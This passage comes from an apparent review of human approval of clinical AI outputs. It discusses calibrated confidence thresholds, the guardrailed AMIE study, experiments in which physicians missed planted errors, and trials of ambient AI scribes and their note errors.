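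Fixed rules also depend on correct information about the case. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's medical chatbot AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) with patients of a Boston clinic. The study excluded pregnant patients and mental health complaints, and staff screened the bookings for both. Two of the 114 patients who started a chat still had an excluded concern, because they wanted to talk about something other than the reason on their booking. An agent therefore has to apply the rules again as it receives more information.

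The other common method is a confidence threshold. The agent estimates how likely each draft is to be correct, and drafts below a set probability go to a person. This works only if the estimates are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the agent is correct. For example, about 97 in 100 of the drafts it rates at 97% should be correct.

Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 replies about test results and the hospital sets the threshold at 95%. The agent rates 800 drafts at 97%, and these go straight to patients. It rates the other 200 at 82%, and a physician reviews them. In both rows below, the agent makes 60 errors in total.

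| | Errors in the 800 drafts sent without review | Errors in the 200 drafts the physician reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence is calibrated | 24 | 36 |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 48 | 12 |

With calibrated confidence, the physician reads a fifth of the drafts and has the chance to catch more than half of the errors. If confidence is unrelated to accuracy, the same amount of reading covers only a fifth of the errors, no better than reading 200 drafts chosen at random, and twice as many errors reach patients as the hospital expected. The hospital could easily miss this fault, because the agent's average confidence and its accuracy are both 94% in either case. To detect it, the hospital would have to compare confidence with accuracy separately for the high-confidence and low-confidence drafts.

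A hospital can correct some miscalibration. If drafts rated at 97% are right 92% of the time, but higher ratings still go with fewer errors, the hospital can measure the gap and raise the threshold. If ratings and errors are unrelated, raising the threshold only gives the physician more drafts to read.

The Boston results look like that harder case. Brodeur and colleagues found no association between AMIE's confidence in its diagnoses and their accuracy. Its confidence rose as the conversation went on, whether or not it was moving toward the right diagnosis. They note that studies of physicians have found the same disconnect. The analysis covers only 98 patients and language models from 2025, so newer systems may do better. But a hospital would need to confirm that on its own cases before using confidence to decide which outputs can go unread.

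A threshold also treats all errors alike, although a 3% chance of error is more serious for a blood thinner than for an appointment reminder. Thongprayoon, Pesce and Cheungpasitporn (2026), in *Clinical Artificial Intelligence Agents in Nephrology*, call uncertainty estimation a critical component of an agent's reasoning, but they keep every action within boundaries set in advance. The cautious way to combine the two methods is to add low-confidence cases to the reviewer's queue and keep every case that the fixed rules put there, even when confidence is high.

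### What the reviewer sees on the screen

Source links don't show what a draft leaves out, so the reviewer also needs the original material, such as the full transcript of a conversation beside the note. Reading all of it takes almost as long as doing the work, so a reviewer will search it for the points that seem doubtful.

Marking changes directs the reviewer's attention to what is new. For the heart-failure patient, the screen could show the drug list from before admission with each addition, deletion and altered dose highlighted. But unmarked lines look as if someone has already checked them, so an old error in the list is likely to stay there. A record of changes is also useful after approval. Miura, Takahashi and Kubota (2026), in *Generative AI Needs a Pilot*, want clinics to keep the AI's draft, the reviewer's edits and the final version, so that an auditor can see who introduced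 or removed a statement.

The screen can also show how unsure the agent is. A percentage misleads the reviewer if it isn't calibrated. A specific warning, for example that two documents give different doses of the diuretic, is more useful because the reviewer can look up both.

Longer explanations may not help doctors. AMIE writes out its reasoning as it works, but Brodeur and colleagues did not show this reasoning to the clinic's doctors, mainly because the doctors would not have had time to read it before the visit. After analysing the reasoning, the researchers concluded that showing it was unlikely to improve the doctors' diagnoses. Vedadi and colleagues cite earlier research in which long text explanations increased the mental effort of using a decision tool.

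When the agent proposes a diagnosis, the screen can show several options with the evidence for and against each. The reviewer is then less likely to treat the first suggestion as settled. However, the review also takes longer, and physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston said its broad lists of diagnoses in complex cases could be a problem.

A stricter design withholds the agent's recommendation until the clinician has recorded their own view. The software then shows both, and the clinician has to resolve any difference. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first diagnosis a doctor hears influences their later judgment. The Boston supervisors warned of this, and AMIE seems to have influenced the doctors there. They received its list of possible diagnoses before they met the patient, and in 57% of the cases where they had read it, they thought it had definitely or probably changed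 what they did in the visit. It is harder to tell whether the change was for the better. Clinicians lose the time the agent would have saved when its recommendation is withheld, so this design makes sense for a difficult diagnosis but makes little sense for a routine letter.

These displays help only if the reviewer sees them. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, the Boston doctors said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's output before the appointment. Research staff sent it by email, outside the patient record. Some doctors also found it inefficient that the text didn't arrive when they normally prepared for a visit, because they had to review the same patient twice.

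### Who may review

The reviewer needs the authority to approve the action and enough knowledge of the patient to notice any problems with it. A reviewer doesn't always have both. In the Boston study, when a resident saw the patient, the resident received AMIE's transcript, but the senior physician who had to oversee the final plan did not.

Miura and colleagues propose that advanced practice nurses review the AI's text first. These nurses, such as nurse practitioners, have further training and in many places can treat patients themselves. The proposal responds to what they call the "verification tax", the work of finding subtle errors in text that reads as if it were finished. If a clinic doesn't assign this work to anyone, the physician ends up doing it, and the AI has only replaced one kind of work with another.

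Under the proposal, the nurse reviews messages to patients, draft visit notes and low-risk triage that follows a written protocol. The nurse removes invented statements, checks the text against the chart, puts it in plain language and adds warning signs for the patient to watch for. The nurse forwards a message to the physician if it implies a new diagnosis or treatment, or concerns medicines beyond a refill. The physician signs every note, but the nurse escalates those with an uncertain diagnosis, a contradictory history or missing information that is important to safety. Diagnosis remains the physician's responsibility, and changes to medication need an authorised prescriber. A hard stop prevents the AI from placing orders, prescriptions or referrals. In countries with few advanced practice nurses, Miura and colleagues would have senior registered nurses or nurses who specialise in information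 systems do the first review.

The idea comes from an opinion article and has not been tested in a trial. Its main weakness, which Miura and colleagues acknowledge, is that it may move the burden to nurses unless the clinic gives them protected time. Two reviewers can also be less than twice as safe as one, because the physician saves time on a note only by reading it less closely, and safety then depends mainly on the nurse's check.

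### A tested design: guardrailed AMIE

Vedadi and colleagues at Google tested a complete approval step in 2025. Their version of AMIE, guardrailed AMIE, interviews the patient by text chat but is not allowed to give individual medical advice, which they define as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to that patient. A physician reviews the case later, at a time they choose, and decides what to tell the patient.

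AMIE uses three AI agents. The first interviews the patient by taking a general history, forming a list of possible diagnoses and asking questions that could distinguish between them. It then summarises the patient's account so that the patient can correct it. The second agent checks every reply for individual advice before the patient sees it and can rewrite the reply up to three times. This agent is separate because a model tuned to be helpful may offer a diagnosis when a worried patient presses for one. When one patient asked whether it could be cancer, AMIE acknowledged the worry and said that it could not discuss specific possibilities. The third agent writes a note with the patient's account, the findings, a diagnosis and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

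The physician works in an interface the study calls a clinician cockpit, which ten outpatient physicians helped design. It shows the transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the message on the right. The physician can edit the note and message, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. Nothing reaches the patient without that decision, which puts the design at Level I of the AMA's autonomous category.

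Patient actors played 60 scenarios in the test. Half involved conditions that physician associates (called physician assistants in the United States) should be able to handle independently under British guidance, and the rest involved other conditions. Each actor played the same scenario three times: once with guardrailed AMIE, once with a primary care physician early in their career, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The two groups of clinicians, with 20 people in each, followed the same ban on individual advice as AMIE and wrote the same kind of note and message. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Independent physicians then rated the results, and an AI model scored the diagnoses against the scenarios' answers.

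| Share of scenarios | Guardrailed AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview contained no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits improved the diagnosis | 6.7% | 16.7% | 20.0% |
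| Overall result rated poor or worse | 20% | 25% | 35% |

AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning symptoms in the scenarios, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians. But its errors could affect the diagnosis. In one case, AMIE left pain in the upper right abdomen out of the note and therefore ranked an inflamed gallbladder as less likely.

The most important result for the design of approval is that the physicians' edits did not reliably improve decisions, although the approval step kept a physician accountable for each one. The physicians thought that about 40% of the sections they reviewed, across all three groups, needed clinically important changes. Yet their edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in only four of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. Independent raters judged that 43.3% of the messages had not received the right edits.

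This result has several possible explanations. A diagnosis that is already good has more room to get worse than to improve, which may explain part of the difference between AMIE and the clinicians. Many edits shortened AMIE's long notes or added advice to seek more urgent care, and a diagnosis score does not capture these changes. The reviewers had no training in the task, and they and the raters may have understood the note's purpose differently. Whatever the reason, an agent that had learned from these edits might have become worse at diagnosis. This raises a concern about proposals, such as that of Thongprayoon and colleagues, to have agents learn from clinicians' corrections. Other experiments have directly measured how often reviewers notice an agent's errors.

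The time saving was moderate. Reviewing an AMIE case took about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken physicians in an earlier study. Reviewing AMIE's cases took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote more. In interviews, reviewers described the work as demanding and wanted to be able to contact the patient directly with questions, which the cockpit did not allow.

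The comparison with clinicians should be interpreted cautiously. Physicians are not used to working by text chat without giving a diagnosis, and the clinicians in the study had not been trained for it. Actors with prepared answers are easier to interview than real patients, and the 60 constructed scenarios do not represent a clinic's usual mix of cases. A single rater judged whether each interview contained individual advice, although three raters had agreed only 80% of the time on earlier conversations. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

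### Follow-up with real patients

The Boston study tested AMIE in a real clinic between April and November 2025, with a different kind of oversight. AMIE was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, framed as topics to discuss at their appointment. A physician watched every chat live over a shared screen, ready to stop it, and spoke to the patient immediately afterwards. The patient saw a primary care clinician, not necessarily their usual one, up to five days later.

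Of the 100 patients who completed the chat, 98 went on to the appointment. The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They interjected three times, once to correct AMIE when it described a past operation as upcoming. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases and ranked it first in 56%. Raters who did not know the source found its treatment plans about as safe and appropriate as the doctors', but less practical and less cost-effective. The doctors had more information, since they could examine the patient and read both the record and AMIE's transcript.

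These results suggest that the interview is safe under live supervision for adults with a computer and a single non-emergency complaint. They provide little evidence about delayed approval, because a supervisor had already corrected any errors they noticed before the appointment. Live supervision also occupies a physician for the whole conversation, which removes the main reason for delegating it.

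In February 2026, Schaekermann and Chen announced a larger test in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google would work with Included Health, an American healthcare provider, to compare conversational AI with standard practice in online care. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes that study as ongoing. Until it or another trial reports results for cases that a physician approves afterwards, the evidence for guardrailed AMIE's approval step comes from simulated consultations with actors playing patients.

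## How well physicians catch errors when they approve

Approval protects a patient only if the reviewer notices errors in the draft. The test of guardrailed AMIE showed how physicians' edits changed its diagnoses, but not how many errors they caught. Researchers can measure this by planting known errors in AI output and counting how many remain after review.

### The arithmetic of review

The number of errors that get past a reviewer depends on the number of drafts (N), the share of drafts that contain an error (e) and the detection rate (d), which is the share of those errors that the reviewer notices and corrects:

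N × e × (1 − d)

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 drafts and 5% of them contain an error. If the physician catches 60% of these 50 errors, 20 get through.

Review also takes time. If C is the cost of reviewing one draft and L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches, review is worth its cost when

d × e × L > C

In the example, d × e is 3%, so the physician catches one error in every 33 drafts. If each review costs $5 of the physician's time, it is worth its cost when an uncaught error would do more than about $167 of harm. That threshold rises to $300 if the detection rate is one third, and to $1,500 if, in addition, only 1% of drafts contain an error. These amounts are only illustrations, but at any of these thresholds review would be worth its cost to catch a wrong dose of a blood thinner and not to catch a clumsy phrase in an appointment reminder.

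The detection rate may fall as the agent improves. A physician who has found nothing wrong in the last hundred drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be fine, and will probably read it faster. She also sees fewer examples of the agent's errors. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and she catches 60% of them. In 1,000 drafts, she catches 30 errors and misses 20. If the error rate dropped to 1% and she still caught 60%, she would miss four, but if her detection rate fell to 20%, she would miss eight. Patients would still be safer than with the old agent, but she would catch only two errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 30.

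Nobody appears to have tested this effect directly on clinical drafts. If it exists, the experiments below probably overstate how many errors physicians catch at work, because the researchers planted errors in 22% to 50% of cases, far more than a hospital would accept from a product. The experiments could also understate it, because participants in a simulation have no real patient to protect and may read less carefully than they would in a clinic.

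The error rate is itself uncertain. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites a company's comparison of two ways of checking the same AI-written notes. Clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. A hospital therefore can't meaningfully combine an error rate from one method with a detection rate from another.

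### Experiments with planted errors

In a randomised trial published in *NEJM AI* in 2026, Qazi, Ali and colleagues studied automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

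Three physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group they came from. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given unchanged recommendations and 73.3% in the group given recommendations with errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group given unchanged recommendations and 76.1% in the other group.

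These averages probably understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the second group's cases contained no planted error. If the faulty recommendations caused the whole loss, the share of correct leading diagnoses fell by almost 29 points in the three cases with planted errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in either group consulted ChatGPT, so some physicians may not have seen the errors.

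The trial shows that physicians can still have automation bias after 20 hours of training. It can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had it. It also can't show whether physicians given faulty advice did worse than they would have without AI. Nor does it measure how often physicians catch errors when they approve drafts, because the participants worked through each case and could ignore the advice, whereas a physician who approves a draft starts from a finished text.

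Biro and colleagues (2025) used a simulated inbox to test something closer to the approval step. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarizes the study. Twenty primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area received 18 patient messages, each with an AI-written reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The physicians could edit each reply before "sending" it, and the researchers checked whether the errors remained.

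On average, the physicians missed 66.6% of the faulty replies. Each faulty reply was missed by at least 13 of the 20 physicians, and only one physician corrected all four. Yet 90% agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. Because the researchers planted only four errors, the average depends heavily on which ones they chose. Even so, the physicians caught only about a third of the errors, far below the 60% in the example above.

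Fox and colleagues collected other measurements of how well people find missing information. In one study, clinicians who had the source document beside them found 50.4% of the facts missing from a summary, which Fox and colleagues regard as an optimistic upper bound. In another, 12 radiologists looked for missing words that a reader could detect from the report alone. They caught 61.8% on average, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. The table applies these rates to 1,000 drafts with 50 errors.

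| What the reviewers checked | Share of errors caught | Errors that would get through, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to patients, with planted errors | 33% | 33 |
| Summaries with missing facts, read beside the source | 50% | 25 |
| Radiology reports with missing words | 62% | 19 |

The tasks differ too much to rank the averages, but none is much above 60%. The range among the radiologists suggests that a hospital's detection rate depends partly on who is reviewing.

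Experience partly protects radiologists from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assessed 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

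Wrong advice from people can have the same effect. In an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, cited in the same paper, people wrote all of the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy regardless of the label. A physician who signs a medical assistant's notes may therefore miss errors too, so it would be unfair to judge the approval of AI drafts against a perfect reviewer.

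Some evidence shows that review works well. *For the record*, a review article on voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces a word that makes no sense in its sentence, so the reader notices it. A language model's errors usually fit the sentence, which may explain why reviewers in the newer experiments caught fewer of them.

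### Drafts in everyday use

Error detection is harder to measure in a working clinic because nobody knows in advance which drafts contain errors. The record shows what physicians changed, but if a physician signs a draft unchanged, the draft may have been correct or the physician may have skimmed it.

Reliable figures on how often clinicians sign drafts unedited are hard to find. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. In the real-world pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and nearly always had to edit the ones they used. The edits suggest that clinicians read these drafts, but a clinician can soften the tone of a message without checking the dose in it.

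*Ambient AI in primary care* surveyed British general practitioners, 141 of whom used an ambient scribe, a tool that records the consultation and drafts the note. Of these users, 44% said they found errors in 10–30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of the documentation, 16% corrected a tenth or less. About half considered the errors insignificant or minor. The answers cover only errors the doctors noticed, so a doctor who missed most errors would report a low rate.

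*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives better evidence of which errors get through, because it used an AI checker to look for errors in the drafts themselves. The drafts that clinicians used contained an average of 0.27 errors, compared with 0.69 in the comparison group, so clinicians seem to reject many of the bad drafts. But a larger share of the errors in the drafts they used involved subtle clinical reasoning, such as failing to send an urgent case for further care or leaving out advice on when to seek help.

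These results do not fully agree with those from the simulated inbox, where Fox and colleagues found that physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This may be because clinicians in a real inbox discard drafts with obvious mistakes before editing, which leaves them with the subtle ones. The AI checker may also have made mistakes.

Reviewing drafts can take considerable time. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that pace, a physician with 20 visits a day would spend an hour and a half on review. It is also unclear whether drafts save time on messages. A Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, reported in C4TBH's *AI drafts for patient portal replies may increase primary care clinician editing*, found that drafts could add editing work in some cases.

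A hospital could measure how often its reviewers catch errors by putting a few drafts with known errors into the review queue. It would have to tell reviewers about this and block the planted drafts from taking effect even if someone approves them. Studies of agents seldom report this detection rate. A review by Fan and colleagues found that researchers assess clinician oversight less consistently than agent accuracy.

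### Whether displays help

One proposal is to show reviewers how the agent reached its answer. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested whether physicians trust an answer more when they can see the tools used to reach it. They used 315 cases from sources such as medical exams and textbooks, all of which required an image. OpenAI's o3 model answered each case twice, once with and once without tools such as literature search and image analysis. Three physicians then compared the two reasoning traces, the step-by-step accounts of how the model reached its answer, without knowing which trace came from the run with tools.

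The physicians preferred the trace with tools in 265 cases (84.1%), but an AI judge found the final answer correct in only about 110 cases (34.9%). At least 155 of the 265 preferred traces therefore led to a wrong answer.

The physicians also ranked three models' final answers by how willing they would be to adopt them. They ranked 49 of the agent's roughly 205 wrong answers (23.9%) first. This figure is hard to interpret because one answer had to come first in every case, and a wrong one may have been the least bad. They also ranked all but five of the agent's correct answers first, so they could often tell good answers from bad.

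The study measured physicians' trust and did not ask them to find errors. In 119 of the 265 cases, the main reason for their preference was that the agent had cited literature or guidelines. Reviewers can use such citations to check an answer, but the citations can also reassure them without being opened. In 15 of the 50 cases where physicians rejected the agent's reasoning, the agent had found relevant evidence but misapplied it. Newer models are more accurate than the one studied, which dates from 2025, but they could still produce a persuasive reasoning trace for a wrong answer.

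The evidence for warnings is better. Qazi and colleagues ran a second randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), in which 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. The group with the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

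That gain is useful, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial cannot show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light produced it. Half of the recommendations in the trial were wrong, so a red light was often justified. In a clinic where one draft in a hundred contains an error, most warnings could be false, as Ghafouri calculated for AI judges. Physicians might then start to ignore them.

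To help physicians catch omissions, the display can flag facts that may be missing. *CARE* (2026) tested this with three clinicians, who read AI-written summaries with and without flags. The flags alone covered 56.7% of the true omissions. The clinicians independently highlighted about half of the flagged sentences. The other half may include material they would have missed without the flags, as well as false alarms. The study is preliminary because it had only three participants.

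In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians both reviewed lists of the ten most likely omissions from each of 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays, 250 omissions in all. At least one clinician considered 56.4% of them clinically meaningful, but both considered only 28.4% meaningful. A reviewer would therefore spend much of the time on facts that another clinician would leave out. However, 24 of the 25 lists contained at least one omission that both thought mattered.

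AI checkers have trouble with omissions too. Fox and colleagues gave language-model judges pairs of notes, one complete and one with an error. The judges scored the faulty note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50–63% when a fact was missing, where guessing would give 50%. They improved when instructed to list the facts in the transcript and check each one against the note. The improved version caught 36.9% of omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of complete notes. At the same setting, it flagged 44.2% of commercial scribe notes in which an earlier audit had found no error, although the audit may have missed gaps in some of them. A hospital would have to adjust the checker to its own notes before using it.

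No trial yet appears to have tested whether source links help physicians catch a larger share of errors, and a physician who has the links must still decide which statements to check.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, testing a diagnostic system in which the clinician and the AI assess a case independently before the AI writes a synthesis of the two assessments. To apply this to a discharge summary, the physician would have to write a second summary. It would be less work for the physician to name the three facts the summary must contain before opening the draft.

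LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *The Clinician's Veto*, propose hiding the agent's recommendation in some cases. If several treatments are reasonable, the screen would show the options without recommending one. If the agent has seen too few similar cases to give sound advice, the screen would show no recommendation at all, so that the clinician has nothing to defer to. In their survey of 136 American prescribers, respondents preferred this arrangement, but its effect on errors still needs to be tested. The arrangement would also require an agent that can reliably recognise unfamiliar cases.

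### When review makes results worse

The opposing argument is that review can do harm when the agent is more accurate than the reviewer. The physician may replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and patients have to wait for the signature. The first formula leaves this out because it assumes that reviewers only correct errors. If f is the share of correct drafts that the reviewer makes wrong, review reduces the number of errors only when

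e × d > (1 − e) × f

If an agent writes 1,000 drafts with a 5% error rate and the reviewing physician catches a third of the errors, she corrects about 17 drafts. Her review adds more errors than it removes if she introduces errors into more than 17 of the 950 correct drafts. With a 1% error rate, she corrects about three drafts, and the limit falls to three of 990. A more accurate agent therefore leaves less room for mistaken edits. This count treats all errors as equal, and review can still be worthwhile if the errors she catches are more dangerous than those she introduces.

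The evidence for this argument comes mainly from diagnosis. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial that gave some physicians access to a language model and limited others to conventional resources. Physicians with access did not do significantly better, although the model alone scored higher than either group. EMJ's *AI Model Outperforms Physicians in Clinical Reasoning* reports on a 2026 study in *Science* in which a language model outperformed physicians on clinical reasoning tasks. The most direct evidence on approval comes from guardrailed AMIE, where reviewers' edits improved the diagnosis in four of 60 scenarios and worsened it in 13.

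Delay can also do harm. In the palliative care trial in Tennessee, few patients completed a visit when the clinician had to start the referral. Those clinicians were not approving drafts, but the trial shows that much care may never happen if a busy person has to act first.

One reply is that written cases remove the reviewing physician's main advantage over the model, because both read the same text. On the ward, the physician has also examined the patient and may know that he stopped taking his diuretic at home, although the chart still lists it. According to EMJ, the *Science* study acknowledged that current systems still have difficulty with bedside assessment and interpreting images. It called for prospective trials before deployment.

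A reviewer who is less accurate than the agent overall can still catch its errors if the two don't make the same mistakes. A physician may be worse than the agent at ranking rare diagnoses but notice at once that a letter describes the wrong patient. This favours a narrower review, in which the physician checks specified points such as identity, allergies and doses, and changes the diagnosis only for a stated reason. Such a rule might have prevented some of the harmful edits to AMIE's diagnoses, but nobody appears to have tested it.

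The results of Goh and colleagues could also mean that physicians dismissed good advice, in which case they should defer to the model more. Physicians who defer more will spoil fewer correct drafts, but they will also accept more of the model's errors, as they did in the trial by Qazi and colleagues. To reduce both kinds of mistake, reviewers need some way to tell which drafts are wrong. The traffic light is the only display described here that has been shown to help in a randomised trial.

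None of these replies addresses delay. If a correct order for an urgent drug waits an hour for a signature, C should include the harm to the patient as well as the physician's time. For such an order, the burden of review may outweigh its benefit even when the reviewer is good at catching errors.

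## Visit notes and discharge summaries

AI scribes that draft notes have some of the highest adoption rates of any AI tool in American medicine, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026). Delegating notes carries risk because other clinicians later treat the signed note as fact, even though drafting one involves no prescribing and no messages to the patient.

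### From conversation to signed note

*Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* (Preiksaitis, Alvarez and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ambient scribe works in Stanford's emergency department. The physician records the conversation on a phone, and the software puts draft text into the sections of the note template. The finished note includes a statement that a clinician has reviewed it.

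An ambient scribe uses speech recognition to transcribe the recorded visit, then a language model to select what belongs in the draft note. Medical Economics (2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions chest pain, then talks about a grandchild's soccer match before reporting shortness of breath. The model has to connect the two symptoms and leave out the soccer. *For the record* points out that a transcript only has to be faithful to what people said, but choosing what the note can safely omit takes judgement. With dictation software, the physician makes that choice. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* therefore warns against applying evidence from older speech recognition systems to ambient scribes.

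Taylor and colleagues collected examples of mistakes from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft reported an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) as an echocardiogram (an ultrasound scan). Another listed a spouse's anxiety drug as the patient's. One left out the weight loss and fatigue that the patient had talked about, and one added an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the physician had not planned. The first mistake could come from mishearing a word, but in the others the model probably had the right words and assigned, selected or combined them wrongly. The resulting notes read normally, so the physician has to remember the visit to notice the mistakes.

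### Time saved and burnout

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports the larger of the two main randomised trials, conducted at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). Researchers assigned 238 outpatient physicians to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a competing scribe called Nabla, or their usual way of working. Over two months, physicians with Nabla cut their time in notes by 9.5% relative to the control group. Those with DAX cut it by 1.7%, a difference that chance could explain. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the saving per recorded visit may have been larger than these averages.

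*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) describes the other trial, at UW Health in Wisconsin. The researchers randomly divided 66 clinicians, 48 of them physicians, into three waves that started using a scribe from the company Abridge at different times. They used it for a median of 71% of their notes, and their time in notes fell by about 20 minutes per eight-hour day. Work outside working hours also seemed to fall, but converting the logs to eight-hour days had produced some false extreme values. When the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations, this reduction was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

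Rotenstein and colleagues found a similar saving in an observational study of 8,581 clinicians at five US academic institutions, 1,809 of whom adopted scribes. According to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, adoption was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient time, or about 12% of the 2.3 hours the average American physician spends on notes in that time. Together, the three studies suggest that a scribe saves roughly a quarter of an hour in a full clinic day, although one of the two UCLA products saved almost nothing.

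Some studies report much larger savings than the trials in working clinics did. *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports that in simulated primary care visits, documentation took 36.3% of the encounter without an AI scribe and 11.2% with one. Human scribes may also save more time than the software does. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a programme at two academic emergency departments in which human scribes reduced documentation time by 36%, though emergency work differs from the outpatient clinics in the trials. In Europe, *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* covers many more notes, from the healthcare provider Capio, but relies on staff recalling how long documentation took before and after they started using the scribe.

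The effect on burnout looks larger than the effect on time. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* reports that exhaustion fell by 0.44 points in the Wisconsin trial, and that professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points, which was not statistically significant. Afshar and Baumann report that the share of clinicians with high work exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%. At UCLA, work exhaustion on a 0-to-4 scale fell by 0.32 points with DAX and 0.23 with Nabla, though the Nabla result could be due to chance. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study without a control group, found that burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days.

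Clinicians in all these studies knew whether they had a scribe, and people who hope a tool will help may report feeling better. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, rates the evidence as limited. Two companies' products dominate the studies, and the results vary so much that another clinic could plausibly see no improvement in burnout.

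If the improvement in burnout is real, the time saved probably does not account for most of it. A researcher on the five-institution study told Mass General Brigham that such modest savings were unlikely to fully explain the change. Ten clinicians whom the Wisconsin researchers interviewed afterwards described a lower mental load and more attention to the patient. A physician who doesn't have to type or memorise details during the conversation may end the day less tired even if she leaves at the same time.

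### Errors in visit notes

The UC Davis pilot gives the most detailed account of how dangerous the errors are. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and what Taylor and colleagues call accidental inclusions in 9.3%. In these, the draft misattributed or wrongly included something people did discuss.

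Physicians also rated, from 0 to 5, how much harm each error could do if left uncorrected. In 19 drafts (5.3%), at least one error scored 4 or 5, meaning it risked serious harm. These errors included a wrong dose in the treatment plan, a false statement that the patient had diabetes, and the omission of a CT scan the clinician had discussed. If the rated drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 drafts contained an error this serious. However, the physicians were judging their own visits from memory, and newer software may do better.

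Taylor and colleagues also obtained editing data from the vendor for 960 notes. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left 14.9% of the notes unedited. The average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4%, compared with 8.3% for family doctors, yet the specialists gave a perfect score to all 26 drafts they rated. They were presumably rewriting for style, so a hospital can't use the amount of editing to judge how carefully physicians check facts. A sudden drop in one physician's edits could still be a warning sign.

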